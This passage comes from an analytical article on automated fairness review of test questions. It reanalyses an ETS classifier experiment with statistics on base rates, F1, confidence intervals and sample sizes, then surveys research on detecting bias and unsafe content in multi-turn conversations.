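The results also varied by the reason for rejection. The model flagged 75% of the questions that the programme had abandoned because no test had a use for them, and 66% of those with poor statistics, but only 27% of those rejected for fairness. The fairness rejections came almost entirely from English, where the model also flagged 17% of the acceptable questions. It was therefore only about ten percentage points more likely to flag a question with a fairness problem than an acceptable one.

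This result is weaker evidence against fairness classifiers than it appears. The researchers left out all reading and listening passages because of their length. A question such as "How does the narrator feel at the end?" looks harmless whatever happens in the story, so a reviewer may have objected to something in a passage the model never received. The training labels also recorded only whether the programme had rejected a question, not why, so the model had little opportunity to learn what a fairness problem looks like.

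The 27% figure is also imprecise, because only 19% of the rejected test questions had a usable reason on record. That is about 340 questions across nine categories, or fewer than 40 per category if spread evenly.

The researchers suggest that fairness judgements may require cultural knowledge that is hard to get from the text of a question, and conclude that human review remains essential for these judgements. Their results show that a general quality filter can't replace a fairness review, but provide less evidence about whether a classifier trained specifically on fairness issues and given the whole text could.

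### The cost of catching more

When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, recall (which they call sensitivity) for English questions rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Specificity, the share of acceptable questions that the model lets through, fell from 0.83 to 0.31. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 questions in each subject.

| Subject and threshold | Flagged | Acceptable questions among them | Not flagged | Bad questions among them |
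|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.5 | 266 | 119 | 734 | 153 |
| English, 0.25 | 747 | 483 | 253 | 36 |
| Mathematics, 0.5 | 428 | 128 | 572 | 90 |
| Mathematics, 0.25 | 623 | 268 | 377 | 35 |

With the lower threshold, reviewers who read only the flagged English questions would save about a quarter of their work, but one in seven of the questions they skipped would be bad. The researchers report recall for each rejection reason only at a threshold of 0.5, so it isn't clear how many of the 36 bad questions missed at the lower threshold would have fairness problems.

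The researchers think a low threshold makes more sense for machine-written questions, since a test maker can discard flagged questions and generate more. But the model tended to give harder questions a higher probability of rejection. Discarding everything it flagged would probably make the test easier, and the remaining questions would still need a review.

### Checking the answers instead of the text

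Test makers also check questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups who are equally able overall have different chances of answering a question correctly. This check works the same way in every format because it doesn't use the text. According to ETS's *Sensitivity and accessibility* web page, ETS runs a DIF analysis on its test questions after the fairness review.

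The usual calculation sorts test takers into levels by their overall score and compares the groups within each level. At a given level, let R₁ and R₀ be the numbers of people in the reference group (the one that may have an advantage) who answer right and wrong. Let F₁ and F₀ be the same numbers for the other group, called the focal group, and let *n* be the total number of people at that level. Then

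α = Σ (R₁ · F₀ ÷ n) ÷ Σ (R₀ · F₁ ÷ n),

where both sums run over all the levels, and

D = −2.35 × ln α.

A question with a D of 0 favors neither group, and one with a negative D favors the reference group. Test makers generally treat values between −1 and 1 as negligible, and values above 1.5 or below −1.5 as large if chance can't explain them.

Suppose a test asks in which month a library's book sale starts, and the announcement says only "the day after Thanksgiving". For simplicity, suppose also that all test takers have the same level of ability, and that 80 of 100 people who have lived in the United States answer correctly, compared with 60 of 100 who haven't. Then α is (80 × 40) ÷ (20 × 60), or 2.67, and D is −2.3. The question clearly favors people who have lived in the United States, and the calculation would be the same if the announcement were a conversation or an email.

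DIF has serious limits as a safety net, though. It requires answers from hundreds or thousands of people in each group, so test makers can't use it until many people have answered the question. Some programmes collect these answers by adding unscored trial questions to real tests. DIF also works only for groups the test maker has recorded. Luis's illness might distract test takers with a sick relative, but no test maker has a list of those people. DIF is therefore much better suited to KSA issues than to emotion issues.

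A large DIF value doesn't prove that a question is unfair, either. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained DeBERTa to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions and identified the words that most influenced its predictions. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with questions that favored girls, while "growth", "rounded" and "nearest" were associated with questions that favored boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may be better at writing than boys with the same overall score. If so, the questions don't need to be fixed, because writing is part of what the test is meant to measure.

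Some of the other words look more like fairness issues. The names "Karen", "Aaron" and "John" were associated with questions that favored white students. In one question, the phrase "dog walks" seemed to favor students without disabilities, possibly because some disabled students can't walk a dog.

Predictions of this kind are not yet accurate enough for a test maker to check a new format for DIF before anybody takes the test. The model explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white students, a comparison for which there was much less data. The questions had also all been written under fairness guidelines, so the model was trained on few examples of blatant bias. Maeda and Lu warn that in AI-written questions, it may miss bias that would be obvious to a human reviewer.

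### Reviewers also miss things and disagree

DIF can be used to check how well human reviewers catch unfair questions. On the Duolingo English Test, reviewers approved both human-written and AI-written questions for fairness. The two sets still had DIF, in similar amounts overall, though the amounts differed for some groups of test takers. Some of this DIF may reflect real differences in skill, but reviewers probably missed some unfair questions of both kinds. One remedy is to choose reviewers whose backgrounds are as varied as those of the test takers.

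Reviewers' backgrounds can also affect how strict they are. In one study, 104 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a Google chatbot. Asian raters judged 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, and white raters 28.7%. Only 21 Asian and 25 white raters took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In simulations based on these ratings, the reliability of a team's verdicts rose from about 62% with three members to 70% with ten.

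Those raters judged conversations that people had designed to provoke the chatbot, which is a different task from finding references to Thanksgiving. Trained fairness reviewers may well agree with each other more often. But ETS acknowledges that its guidelines "cannot eliminate all subjectivity" and that some people will reject material that others accept.

Statistical models can correct for part of this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which testing specialists already use to deal with strict and lenient examiners. In its simplest form, the probability *P* that a reviewer flags a text follows

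ln (P ÷ (1 − P)) = t + s,

where *t* depends on the text and *s* is the reviewer's severity. For a borderline text with *t* = 0, an average reviewer (*s* = 0) has a 50% chance of flagging it. For a strict reviewer with *s* = 1 the chance is 73%, and for a lenient one with *s* = −1 it is 27%.

Differences in reviewer strictness matter when a test maker adds a format. If a strict reviewer labels all the conversations and a lenient one labels all the talks, conversations will seem to have more fairness issues than they do, and a classifier will seem to miss more of them. The model can separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the format only if some reviewers label both formats.

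A classifier trained on reviewers' labels learns their mistakes too, so human error is a weak reason to let a classifier approve texts. It is a better reason to use several reviewers and check for DIF afterwards.

### How much a classifier catches on a fixed budget

Reviewers have limited time, so a useful measure is how many issues a classifier finds while raising few false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* reports this for a classifier that screens chatbot conversations. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 for 14 kinds of harm and flags the text if the highest score passes a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of safe texts, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies.

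Other models with similar F1 scores did much worse under this limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model given the policy in its prompt, nearly matched the classifier's F1 on requests (88.5 against 88.8). But with at most 5% false alarms, it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Its scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to limit false alarms also excluded many real violations. A prompted model may therefore be good at applying written rules but bad at ranking drafts for reviewers.

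Suppose a fairness classifier performed as well on test texts as Iris Content Guard does on requests, and that 200 of 1,000 drafts had an issue. It would flag 157 of those 200, along with 40 clean drafts. Reviewers would find most of the issues by reading the flagged drafts first, about a fifth of the total, but the 803 unflagged drafts would still contain 43 issues, so the classifier's results would not justify skipping them.

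### When the format changes but the threshold doesn't

These figures depend on a separate threshold for each format. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, Iris Content Guard wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe replies, although its training data included both formats. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which gives a verdict instead of using a threshold, wrongly flagged fewer safe requests (4.8%) than safe replies (10.1%). A test maker therefore can't predict from the false alarm rate on one format whether the rate on another will be higher or lower.

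It is easier to notice when a classifier flags too many texts than when it flags too few. Without its calibration loss, UniGuard would have sent reviewers about three times as much new material as intended, and they would soon have complained. In the ETS experiment, GPT-4 with examples flagged far fewer texts in the new formats than in the familiar ones. A test maker who looked only at the flags might have concluded that the new drafts had fewer issues, when about a quarter of them had one.

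The only way to find out is for people to read unflagged texts as well. Iris Content Guard advises users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, but a useful sample is large. If a quarter of a test maker's conversations have an issue, reviewers must read about 200 to find 50 problematic ones. If the classifier catches 35 of those 50, its recall is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 problematic conversations, or nearly 1,300 in total. A test maker that needs only a few hundred conversations would do less work by reviewing them all.

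## How much of the measured drop is real

The four views draw different lessons from the same fall in the ETS scores, but the change of format does not account for all of that fall. The two test sets have different base rates, and F1 falls with the base rate even when a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same. The set of new formats is also so small that chance could explain many of the differences within it.

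Stowe and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 but not how many texts each method caught. Readers can work out the counts from the sizes of the test sets. The in-domain set has 24 problematic texts and 24 clean ones, and the out-of-domain set has 15 problematic and 51 clean. For example, a recall of 0.54 on the in-domain set means that the method caught 13 of the 24 problematic texts, and a precision of 0.72 then means that it wrongly flagged five clean ones. The counts, adjusted scores, intervals and significance levels given below for the ETS methods do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from its tables in this way, with the misprinted recall of 0.67 read as 0.07.

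### What a lower base rate does to F1

Let *r* be a classifier's recall, *f* the share of clean texts it wrongly flags, and *k* the number of clean texts for each problematic one. The general formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) then simplifies to

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f · k).

The classifier determines the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*, but *k*, the number of negative cases per positive case, depends only on the test set. It is 1 in the in-domain set and 3.4 in the out-of-domain set, so the same false alarm rate counts more than three times as heavily in the second. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. Its F1 is 0.84 when half the cases are positive and 0.02 when one in a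 thousand is.

The data-driven prompt alone caught 13 of the 24 problematic texts in familiar formats, with five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.62. If it had worked equally well on the new formats, its F1 there would have been

2 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 0.54 + 0.21 × 3.4) = 0.48.

It scored 0.47. The fall from 0.62 therefore needs no format effect to explain it.

The same prompt with self-correction and examples caught 17 of the 24, with three false alarms. If those rates had held, the new base rate would have lowered its F1 from 0.77 to 0.66, but it fell to 0.22. The extra drop came from recall, because the method caught two of the 15 problematic texts instead of the expected 10 or 11. Its precision was 0.67, close to the 0.62 expected from the new base rate.

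The table below makes the same calculation for all 18 combinations of method and settings and averages the results by kind of method.

| Kind of method | F1, familiar formats | F1 expected from the new base rate alone | F1, new formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four encoders | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Two topic filters | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Six prompts without examples | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Six prompts with examples | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

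Across all 18, average F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.26, and the base rate accounts for a little over a quarter of that drop. Nearly all of the rest is in the encoders and the prompts with examples, the methods that learned most directly from labelled texts in the familiar formats. Prompts without examples did slightly better on the new formats than the base rate alone would predict.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that a change of base rate can also reverse a ranking. On familiar formats, the data-driven prompt alone beat DeBERTa by 0.62 to 0.59 (printed as 0.58 in the paper). DeBERTa had no false alarms there, so a lower base rate would not have hurt its score, and it should have won on the new formats by 0.59 to 0.48. Instead it lost by 0.24 to 0.47, so its performance fell further behind the prompt's than the raw scores suggest.

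### Measures that do not depend on the base rate

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to compare recall and the false alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a single number, the average of recall and specificity, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, the data-driven prompt alone scored about the same on the two sets (0.67 and 0.65), while the version with self-correction and examples fell from 0.79 to 0.56.

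Balanced accuracy also shows that the self-corrected generic prompt did no better than guessing on familiar formats, which is not clear from its F1 of 0.40. It flagged eight of the 24 problematic texts and eight of the 24 clean ones, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5. On the new formats, its F1 rose only slightly, but its balanced accuracy rose to 0.63.

Collot and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for a different purpose, estimating how often language models misbehave, where false alarms and misses both distort the estimate. In one of their examples, two classifiers check 1,000 texts, of which 83 break a rule. The first catches 63 with 133 false alarms, and the second catches 47 with 69. F1 ranks the second classifier higher, while balanced accuracy ranks the first higher. A test maker would probably prefer the first too, because it catches 16 more issues with 64 more false alarms,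 or four unnecessary readings for each additional issue. That preference depends on how much a missed issue matters compared with an unnecessary reading, which neither score measures.

F1 can also be recalculated as if both sets had the same base rate, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls prevalence calibration. If half the texts in each set were problematic, F1 would drop between the sets from 0.62 to 0.57 for the data-driven prompt alone, and from 0.77 to 0.23 for the version with self-correction and examples.

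These measures correct only for the base rate. Baygin and colleagues warn that case mix often changes along with the base rate, so a measure that is stable in theory may still not be comparable across datasets.

### How many texts the scores rest on

Each of the 18 methods caught between zero and seven of the 15 problematic texts in the new formats. This table lists the methods with 95% intervals for their recall.

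| Caught, of 15 | Recall | 95% interval | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.70 | Data-driven prompt alone; guideline prompt, self-corrected |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.58 | Data-driven prompt with examples; data-driven and generic prompts, self-corrected |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.52 | Topic filter from data; guideline prompt alone |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.45 | BERT-base |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.38 | RoBERTa-large; DeBERTa; guideline prompt with examples; data-driven prompt, self-corrected, with examples |
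| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.30 | Topic filter from guidelines; generic prompt with examples; generic and guideline prompts, self-corrected, with examples |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 | BERT-large; generic prompt alone |

These are Wilson intervals. For a recall of *p* on *n* problematic texts, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with *z* = 1.96. The more familiar textbook interval, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small sets. For BERT-large it would run from zero to zero, as if 15 misses proved that the model could never catch anything. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 test items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) and *Estimating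 Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also favor Wilson intervals for small samples.

F1 is not a simple proportion, so its interval has to be calculated differently. With the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest, the highest F1 on the new formats, 0.50, has a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72. BERT-base's F1 of 0.32 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.59.

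#### Familiar formats against new ones

Most of the large drops in recall are too big to be due to chance. For the data-driven prompt with self-correction and examples, recall fell from 17 of 24 to 2 of 15, a loss of 58 percentage points (95% interval: 26 to 75). If the true recall were the same in both groups, a difference that large would occur less than one time in a thousand, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two separate groups.

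BERT-large and four more of the six prompts with examples also have drops that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But with 18 methods tested, about one could pass by chance, and only the prompt discussed earlier passes a threshold strict enough to account for this. The BERT-large result may also reflect one unlucky training run.

The data-driven prompt alone had a recall of 0.54 on familiar formats and 0.47 on new ones. The interval for the difference runs from 36 points lower on new formats to 23 points higher, so the result is compatible with either no format effect or a serious one.

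#### One method against another

Hardly any ranking of one method above another on the new formats is statistically significant. All 18 methods classified the same texts, so the usual test is McNemar's, which Baygin and colleagues also recommend. It uses only the texts that one method caught and the other missed. If one method caught seven texts and another caught two, the evidence for a difference is strongest when the first method also caught those two. That leaves five disagreements, all in favor of the first method. If the methods were equally good, five disagreements would all favor the same method one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, so even then the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

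The difference between seven texts caught and zero is statistically significant. Seven against one is significant only if the better method also caught the one text that the other did. The paper does not report which texts each method caught, so the only certain conclusion is that the data-driven prompt alone and the self-corrected guideline prompt beat BERT-large and the uncorrected generic prompt. BERT-base, the best encoder in the appendix, caught three texts, which is not significantly fewer than seven. The data therefore neither confirm nor refute that small models are competitive on new formats.

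### What the held-out texts cannot separate

Even the drops that are too large to be chance may not be due entirely to format, because the two sets of texts differ in several other ways.

Stowe and colleagues give one score for conversations and written requests together. Of the 15 problematic texts, eight are conversations and seven are written requests, so a method that caught seven could have caught all the written requests and no conversations, or seven conversations and no written requests. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating the sub-tasks of a benchmark separately for this reason, but that would hardly help here because there are so few texts of each type. If a method caught four of the eight conversations, the interval for its recall would run from 0.22 to 0.78.

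Six of the seven problematic written requests have a KSA issue and one has an emotion issue. Among the conversations, five have a KSA issue and four have an emotion issue. KSA issues are also less common in the familiar formats, and that difference alone would halve the recall of a classifier that caught only emotion issues.

The ranking of the methods also suggests that the kind of issue matters. The five methods that caught at least five texts in the new formats are also the five with the highest recall on KSA issues. This is partly circular, because many of the KSA issues used to calculate that recall come from the new formats. Still, the finding that prompts without examples carry over better could be the same result as the finding that they are better at KSA issues.

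The researchers held out whole item types, so the new formats may also differ in topic. A prompt that lists housing shortages, for example, could do worse on the new formats simply because fewer of those texts are about housing.

ETS had rejected every text in the collection, so the rate of false alarms on usable drafts is unknown. Using only rejected drafts probably has little effect on recall, since ETS would normally reject a draft with a recognized fairness issue.

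Using only rejected drafts also raises the base rate. If ETS accepts as many drafts as it rejects, about one in ten of all drafts would have a fairness issue, compared with one in five of the rejected drafts. If the data-driven prompt alone kept its in-domain error rates, it would flag about 242 of every 1,000 drafts, and only 54 of those would have an issue. Its precision would be 0.22, compared with 0.72 in the paper.

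### A test that could isolate the effect of format

A better test would use the same cases in every format. The researchers could start with short talks, some fair and some unfair, and rewrite each as a conversation and as an email. They should also rewrite each one as another talk, to check whether a drop comes from the rewriting itself, for example because a language model's wording is blander than the original.

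Experts would then label every version without seeing the others, since a rewrite can remove an issue or add one. At least two or three people should label each text, because reviewers can disagree and Stowe and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. The main comparison would include only cases where the experts find the same issue in all four versions. The other cases are worth reporting separately because they show how often changing the format changes the correct label.

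#### How many cases it would need

The most detailed guidance on sample size comes from medicine, where researchers test models that predict illness. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, and 200 of each for checking calibration in detail. They regard such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 for measures such as recall. By their formula, the number of problematic texts needed for an interval of width *w* is

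n = p(1 − p) ÷ (w ÷ 3.92)².

Estimating a recall of 0.5 with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 384 problematic texts in each format. If one in five texts is problematic, reviewers would have to label about 1,900 texts per format to find that many. An interval twice as wide requires only 96 problematic texts per format, which is close to the rule of thumb.

Matching the cases makes a drop easier to detect because differences in difficulty between cases largely cancel out. The next table is based on an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level.

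| Goal | Problematic cases needed |
|---|---|
| Measure recall in one format to within 10 points | 96 |
| Measure recall in one format to within 5 points | 384 |
| Detect a drop from 0.60 to 0.45, different texts in each format | 173 in each format |
| Detect the same drop, same cases in both formats | 85 |
| Detect a 10-point drop, same cases in both formats | 155 |

The figures for matched cases also depend on the assumption that the classifier catches 5% of cases only in the new format, and 20% (for the larger drop) or 15% (for the smaller one) only in the old format. If results changed more often in both directions, the test would need more cases.

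A reasonable target would be 200 problematic cases, half with KSA issues and half with emotion issues, which would be enough to detect a 15-point drop for each kind separately. Another 200 clean cases, including drafts that reviewers had accepted, would measure a false alarm rate of around 20% to within about six points. With four versions of each case, there would be 1,600 texts. If three experts each spent a minute on every text, they would need 80 hours in total, before any allowance for cases whose label changes when they are rewritten.

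The 1,600 texts would come from only 400 independent cases, so the analysis has to treat each case as one unit. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with an invented dataset of 700 measurements from ten people. The interval for accuracy runs from 0.83 to 0.88 if the measurements count as independent, but from 0.68 to 0.92 if each person counts as one unit. All versions of a case must also stay on the same side of the split between training and test texts, because otherwise an encoder could recognize a conversation from having trained on the talk from the same case.

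A smaller version could use existing texts. The dataset that Stowe and colleagues released has 118 problematic texts, 57 with a KSA issue and 74 with an emotion issue. Rewriting each in the other formats would give enough matched cases to detect a 15-point drop overall, but not for each kind of issue separately. Without self-correction and examples, the generic and guideline prompts need no training texts, so researchers could test them on all 118. They would have to train encoders and run self-correction on the prompts several times, holding out a different group of cases each time.

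## What changes when the text is a conversation

Only eight of the problematic texts in the ETS experiment are conversations, too few to show whether conversations are harder to classify than passages. Research on toxic comments, social bias and chatbot safety has much more data. In principle, a conversation could mislead a fairness classifier in at least five ways, some causing misses and others false alarms.

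### Where the errors could come from

Sometimes a problem appears only when two turns are read together. Suppose a woman asks, "What did the doctor tell your brother?" and a man answers, "To spend the summer with his children." Neither sentence is upsetting alone, but together they suggest that the brother is dying. An encoder could connect the two, but one trained on announcements would probably miss the problem because its training data contains few examples that require this. A program that checked one turn at a time would almost certainly miss it.

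A speaker may also reject what another has said. If one colleague claims that older employees can't learn the new software, and a second replies that the oldest person on the team trained everyone else, a classifier that reacts to the first remark will flag the text. Whether this is a false alarm depends on which rules define bias. *BiasGuard* (2025) instructs a language model to treat a text that denies a stereotype as unbiased. A test maker might still want the text flagged, because an older test taker would have to read the insult during an exam. A classifier built on the *BiasGuard* rule would miss it.

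People who know each other leave things unsaid. A man who is asked whether he is free on "the Fourth" may answer that he is driving to his parents' for the fireworks. He has no reason to add that he means the Fourth of July, an American holiday, although someone making a public announcement might. This is a KSA issue, but hardly any words in the exchange indicate it, so classifiers will probably miss some cases like this.

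The effect of speaker labels is harder to predict. BERT saw the word "woman" in pretraining, but fine-tuning on talks doesn't teach the encoder to ignore it at the start of a turn. The label could cause false alarms if "woman" appeared in the training data mainly in texts about discrimination, while labels such as "N:" could cause misses if they appeared mainly in fair texts. A test maker can check this easily by deleting the labels and running the classifier again. All 41 ETS conversations would be usable, because the check only involves comparing the classifier's answers with and without labels.

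Superficial changes of this kind can greatly affect language models' output. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same fairness questions in 22 layouts, which differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. In the median case, layout explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's bias score, depending on the measure. Those scores measure the models' own bias, not their skill at detecting unfair text, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

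A long conversation can hide a problem from a classifier that averages over the whole text. For example, one mention of a hospital in ten turns about booking a meeting room has little effect on the average, so the classifier can miss it. Checking each turn separately avoids this but adds false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 8% of harmless four-turn conversations and 18% of harmless ten-turn ones.

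### Whether context changes the right label

Researchers first asked whether people judge a comment differently when they can see what came before it. For *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups of crowd workers label 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment.

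The label changed for 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless. Toxic comments were rare, so those nine made up more than half of the 16 that were toxic in context. Some of these changes may have come from the switch to different annotators, since each group had only three people.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that most changes went the other way, from toxic to harmless, because the surrounding conversation was usually friendly or neutral. Context can evidently raise or lower the number of texts judged problematic, depending on the collection.

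Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether context helps classifiers. They collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half labelled with context and half without, and trained several models with and without access to the previous comment. They measured how well each model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones (50 is chance). BERT scored between 73.5 and 75.9 without the previous comment and between 73.3 and 74.6 with it. Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of comments, scored 79.3 without the previous comment and 81.9 with it, but the gain was not statistically significant.

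Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context didn't help because so few comments depend on it. This is only partly convincing, since more than half of the toxic comments in their smaller dataset seemed to depend on it. A simpler explanation is that the models had too few toxic comments to learn from. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which leaves about 90 for training and 30 for each test.

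These experiments also differ from test review in what gets labeled. A moderator judges one comment, with the rest of the thread as background, while a fairness reviewer judges the whole conversation. A classifier for test texts therefore always has the context, but whether it can use that context is still an open question.

### Social bias in questions and replies

Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, had far more examples of the difficult kind. They collected 28,343 question-reply pairs about race, gender, region and occupation from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website. Annotators marked each reply as biased, neutral, opposed to bias or irrelevant. They also marked whether a reader needed the question to understand the reply, which was the case for 10,972 pairs.

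The researchers trained a Chinese version of BERT on different parts of this collection. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the four labels and weighted by how common each label is:

| Training data | Input | Replies that stand alone | Replies that need the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reply | Question and reply | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Both kinds of reply | Reply only | 70.4 | 53.3 |
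| Replies that stand alone | Reply only | 71.1 | 45.6 |
| Replies that need the question | Question and reply | 59.2 | 56.4 |

The model in the third row is the closest to a fairness classifier trained on talks and used on conversations. Its score fell by more than 25 points on replies that depend on the question. Much of that gap would remain with better training, because even the model trained specifically on such replies scored only 56.4.

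Adding context-dependent replies to the training data raised the model's score on such replies from 45.6 to 53.3, though it also made the training set larger. Adding the questions raised that score by only another 2.3 points and lowered the score on replies that stand alone by 2.6. The model apparently benefited more from training on context-dependent replies than from seeing the questions. This gives test makers a reason to include some conversations in the training set, even if the model doesn't learn to combine turns very well.

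Replies that reject a prejudice were especially difficult to classify, such as a warning against generalizing in response to a question about whether an ethnic group is bad-tempered. The basic model had an F1 of 35 on these replies, compared with 57 on biased ones. The whole collection had only 454 replies that reject a prejudice, so lack of examples may be the main reason.

Annotators agreed only moderately on which replies needed the question (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the division between the two columns is rough. Still, the problem also occurs outside this website. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that popular chatbots still had worrying safety problems that depend on context.

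### The same models on single texts and on conversations

More recent studies compare the formats directly, and their results are less discouraging. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on stigma, meaning negative judgements about people because of a condition or circumstance such as mental illness. It used 1,138 single texts, in which one person asks for advice, and 1,388 conversations, in which four people take eight turns in total. Language models wrote both sets from structured outlines, and psychologists helped design the quality checks.

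The models had to decide whether a text contained stigma and, if so, what form it took. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Task | One speaker | Four speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any stigma? | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Which stereotype? | 52.9 | 40.9 |
| Which kind of prejudice? | 47.6 | 33.8 |
| Which kind of discrimination? | 51.7 | 43.1 |

Six of the eight models were better at noticing stigma in the group discussions, but all eight were worse at identifying the stereotype. Fong and colleagues suggest that a group discussion offers more cues. In their standard design, one speaker expresses the stigma, one supports it, one is its target and one objects, so the subject comes up repeatedly. An emotion issue in a test conversation might offer similar cues if both speakers dwell on an illness, but a passing reference to the Fourth would not.

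The first row may be somewhat reassuring to a test maker who only needs a yes or no. But the drop in the other rows matters if reviewers want the classifier to identify what is wrong, or if the test maker's rules permit some kinds of content and not others.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models in eight fields, with rules that covered discrimination in hiring and in legal processes. They too found the models more reliable on conversations than on single requests. Their comparison is somewhat closer to a matched one, because they turned the same kinds of safe and unsafe examples into statements, requests and conversations. One might have expected the conversations to be harder, because the user's intention emerges gradually in them.

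By contrast, the Google DeepMind probe did worse on conversations than on short requests. The studies differ in what they detect, how their conversations were written and how long the texts are, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Length is a particular problem. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives one collection of multi-turn attacks only a secondary role because differences in length would confound the comparison. Fong and colleagues also caution that their design doesn't separate the number of speakers from length or turn-taking.

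### Cutting a conversation at the offending turn

A classifier trained on whole conversations has to infer which part led to the label. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier in *CompanionSafe*, which covers AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) and harms such as manipulation and control. Most of the unsafe conversations began harmlessly. Among those with seven exchanges, only 16% had an unsafe first reply.

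For each unsafe conversation, a language model identified the first offending reply. The researchers then made two training examples, one that ended just before that reply and was labeled "safe", and one that ended with it and was labeled "unsafe". In the example of the sick brother, the woman's question alone would be the fair version, and the question with the man's answer would be the unfair one. Because the two versions differ only in the final reply, the classifier has to use that reply to tell them apart.

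The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 cut conversations and compared it with a version trained on the same number of uncut ones. The model trained on cut conversations wrongly flagged 27.1% of safe texts, compared with 45.9% for the other version. Its accuracy was 3.3 points higher, at 73.5%, and its F1 averaged over all categories was one point higher, at 68.3.

The test set had 329 safe and 528 unsafe texts, so the percentages imply that the model trained on cut conversations raised 62 fewer false alarms but missed 34 more unsafe texts than the model trained on uncut ones. Its recall was about 74%, compared with 80%. A test maker who worries most about missed issues might prefer to train on uncut conversations, or would at least want to try a lower threshold. The test texts had also been cut in the same way, which favors the model trained on cut texts.

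The classifier's F1 for unsafe content fell from 77 on its own test set to 42 and 59 on two outside collections of real conversations with AI companions. It still beat Llama Guard 3, which scored 27 and 30 when given the same written policy. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their own conversations are synthetic and were labeled by a language model, though the model agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 390.

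In test conversations, a later turn can repair a fairness issue, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with companion chatbots. If the woman answers, "Oh, the holiday in July," the reference to the Fourth no longer requires outside knowledge, and the full conversation may be fair. Training the classifier on the conversation cut off after the man's turn would still teach it to flag that conversation. An annotator would have to read to the end before marking any turn as the offending one. The method also needs labels for individual turns, which the ETS dataset doesn't have.

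### Turning a conversation into a single text

The other remedy is to change the conversation instead of the classifier's training. *Defensive M2S* (January 2026) keeps only the user's messages and writes them as a hyphenated list, a numbered list, or lines of code. Guardrail models then train on these lists and receive new conversations in the same form. The list format shortens a typical conversation from about 3,100 tokens to fewer than 300.

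The tests used 2,037 conversations in which someone tries to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior. These are the shares that each model caught, averaged over three training runs:

| Guardrail model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
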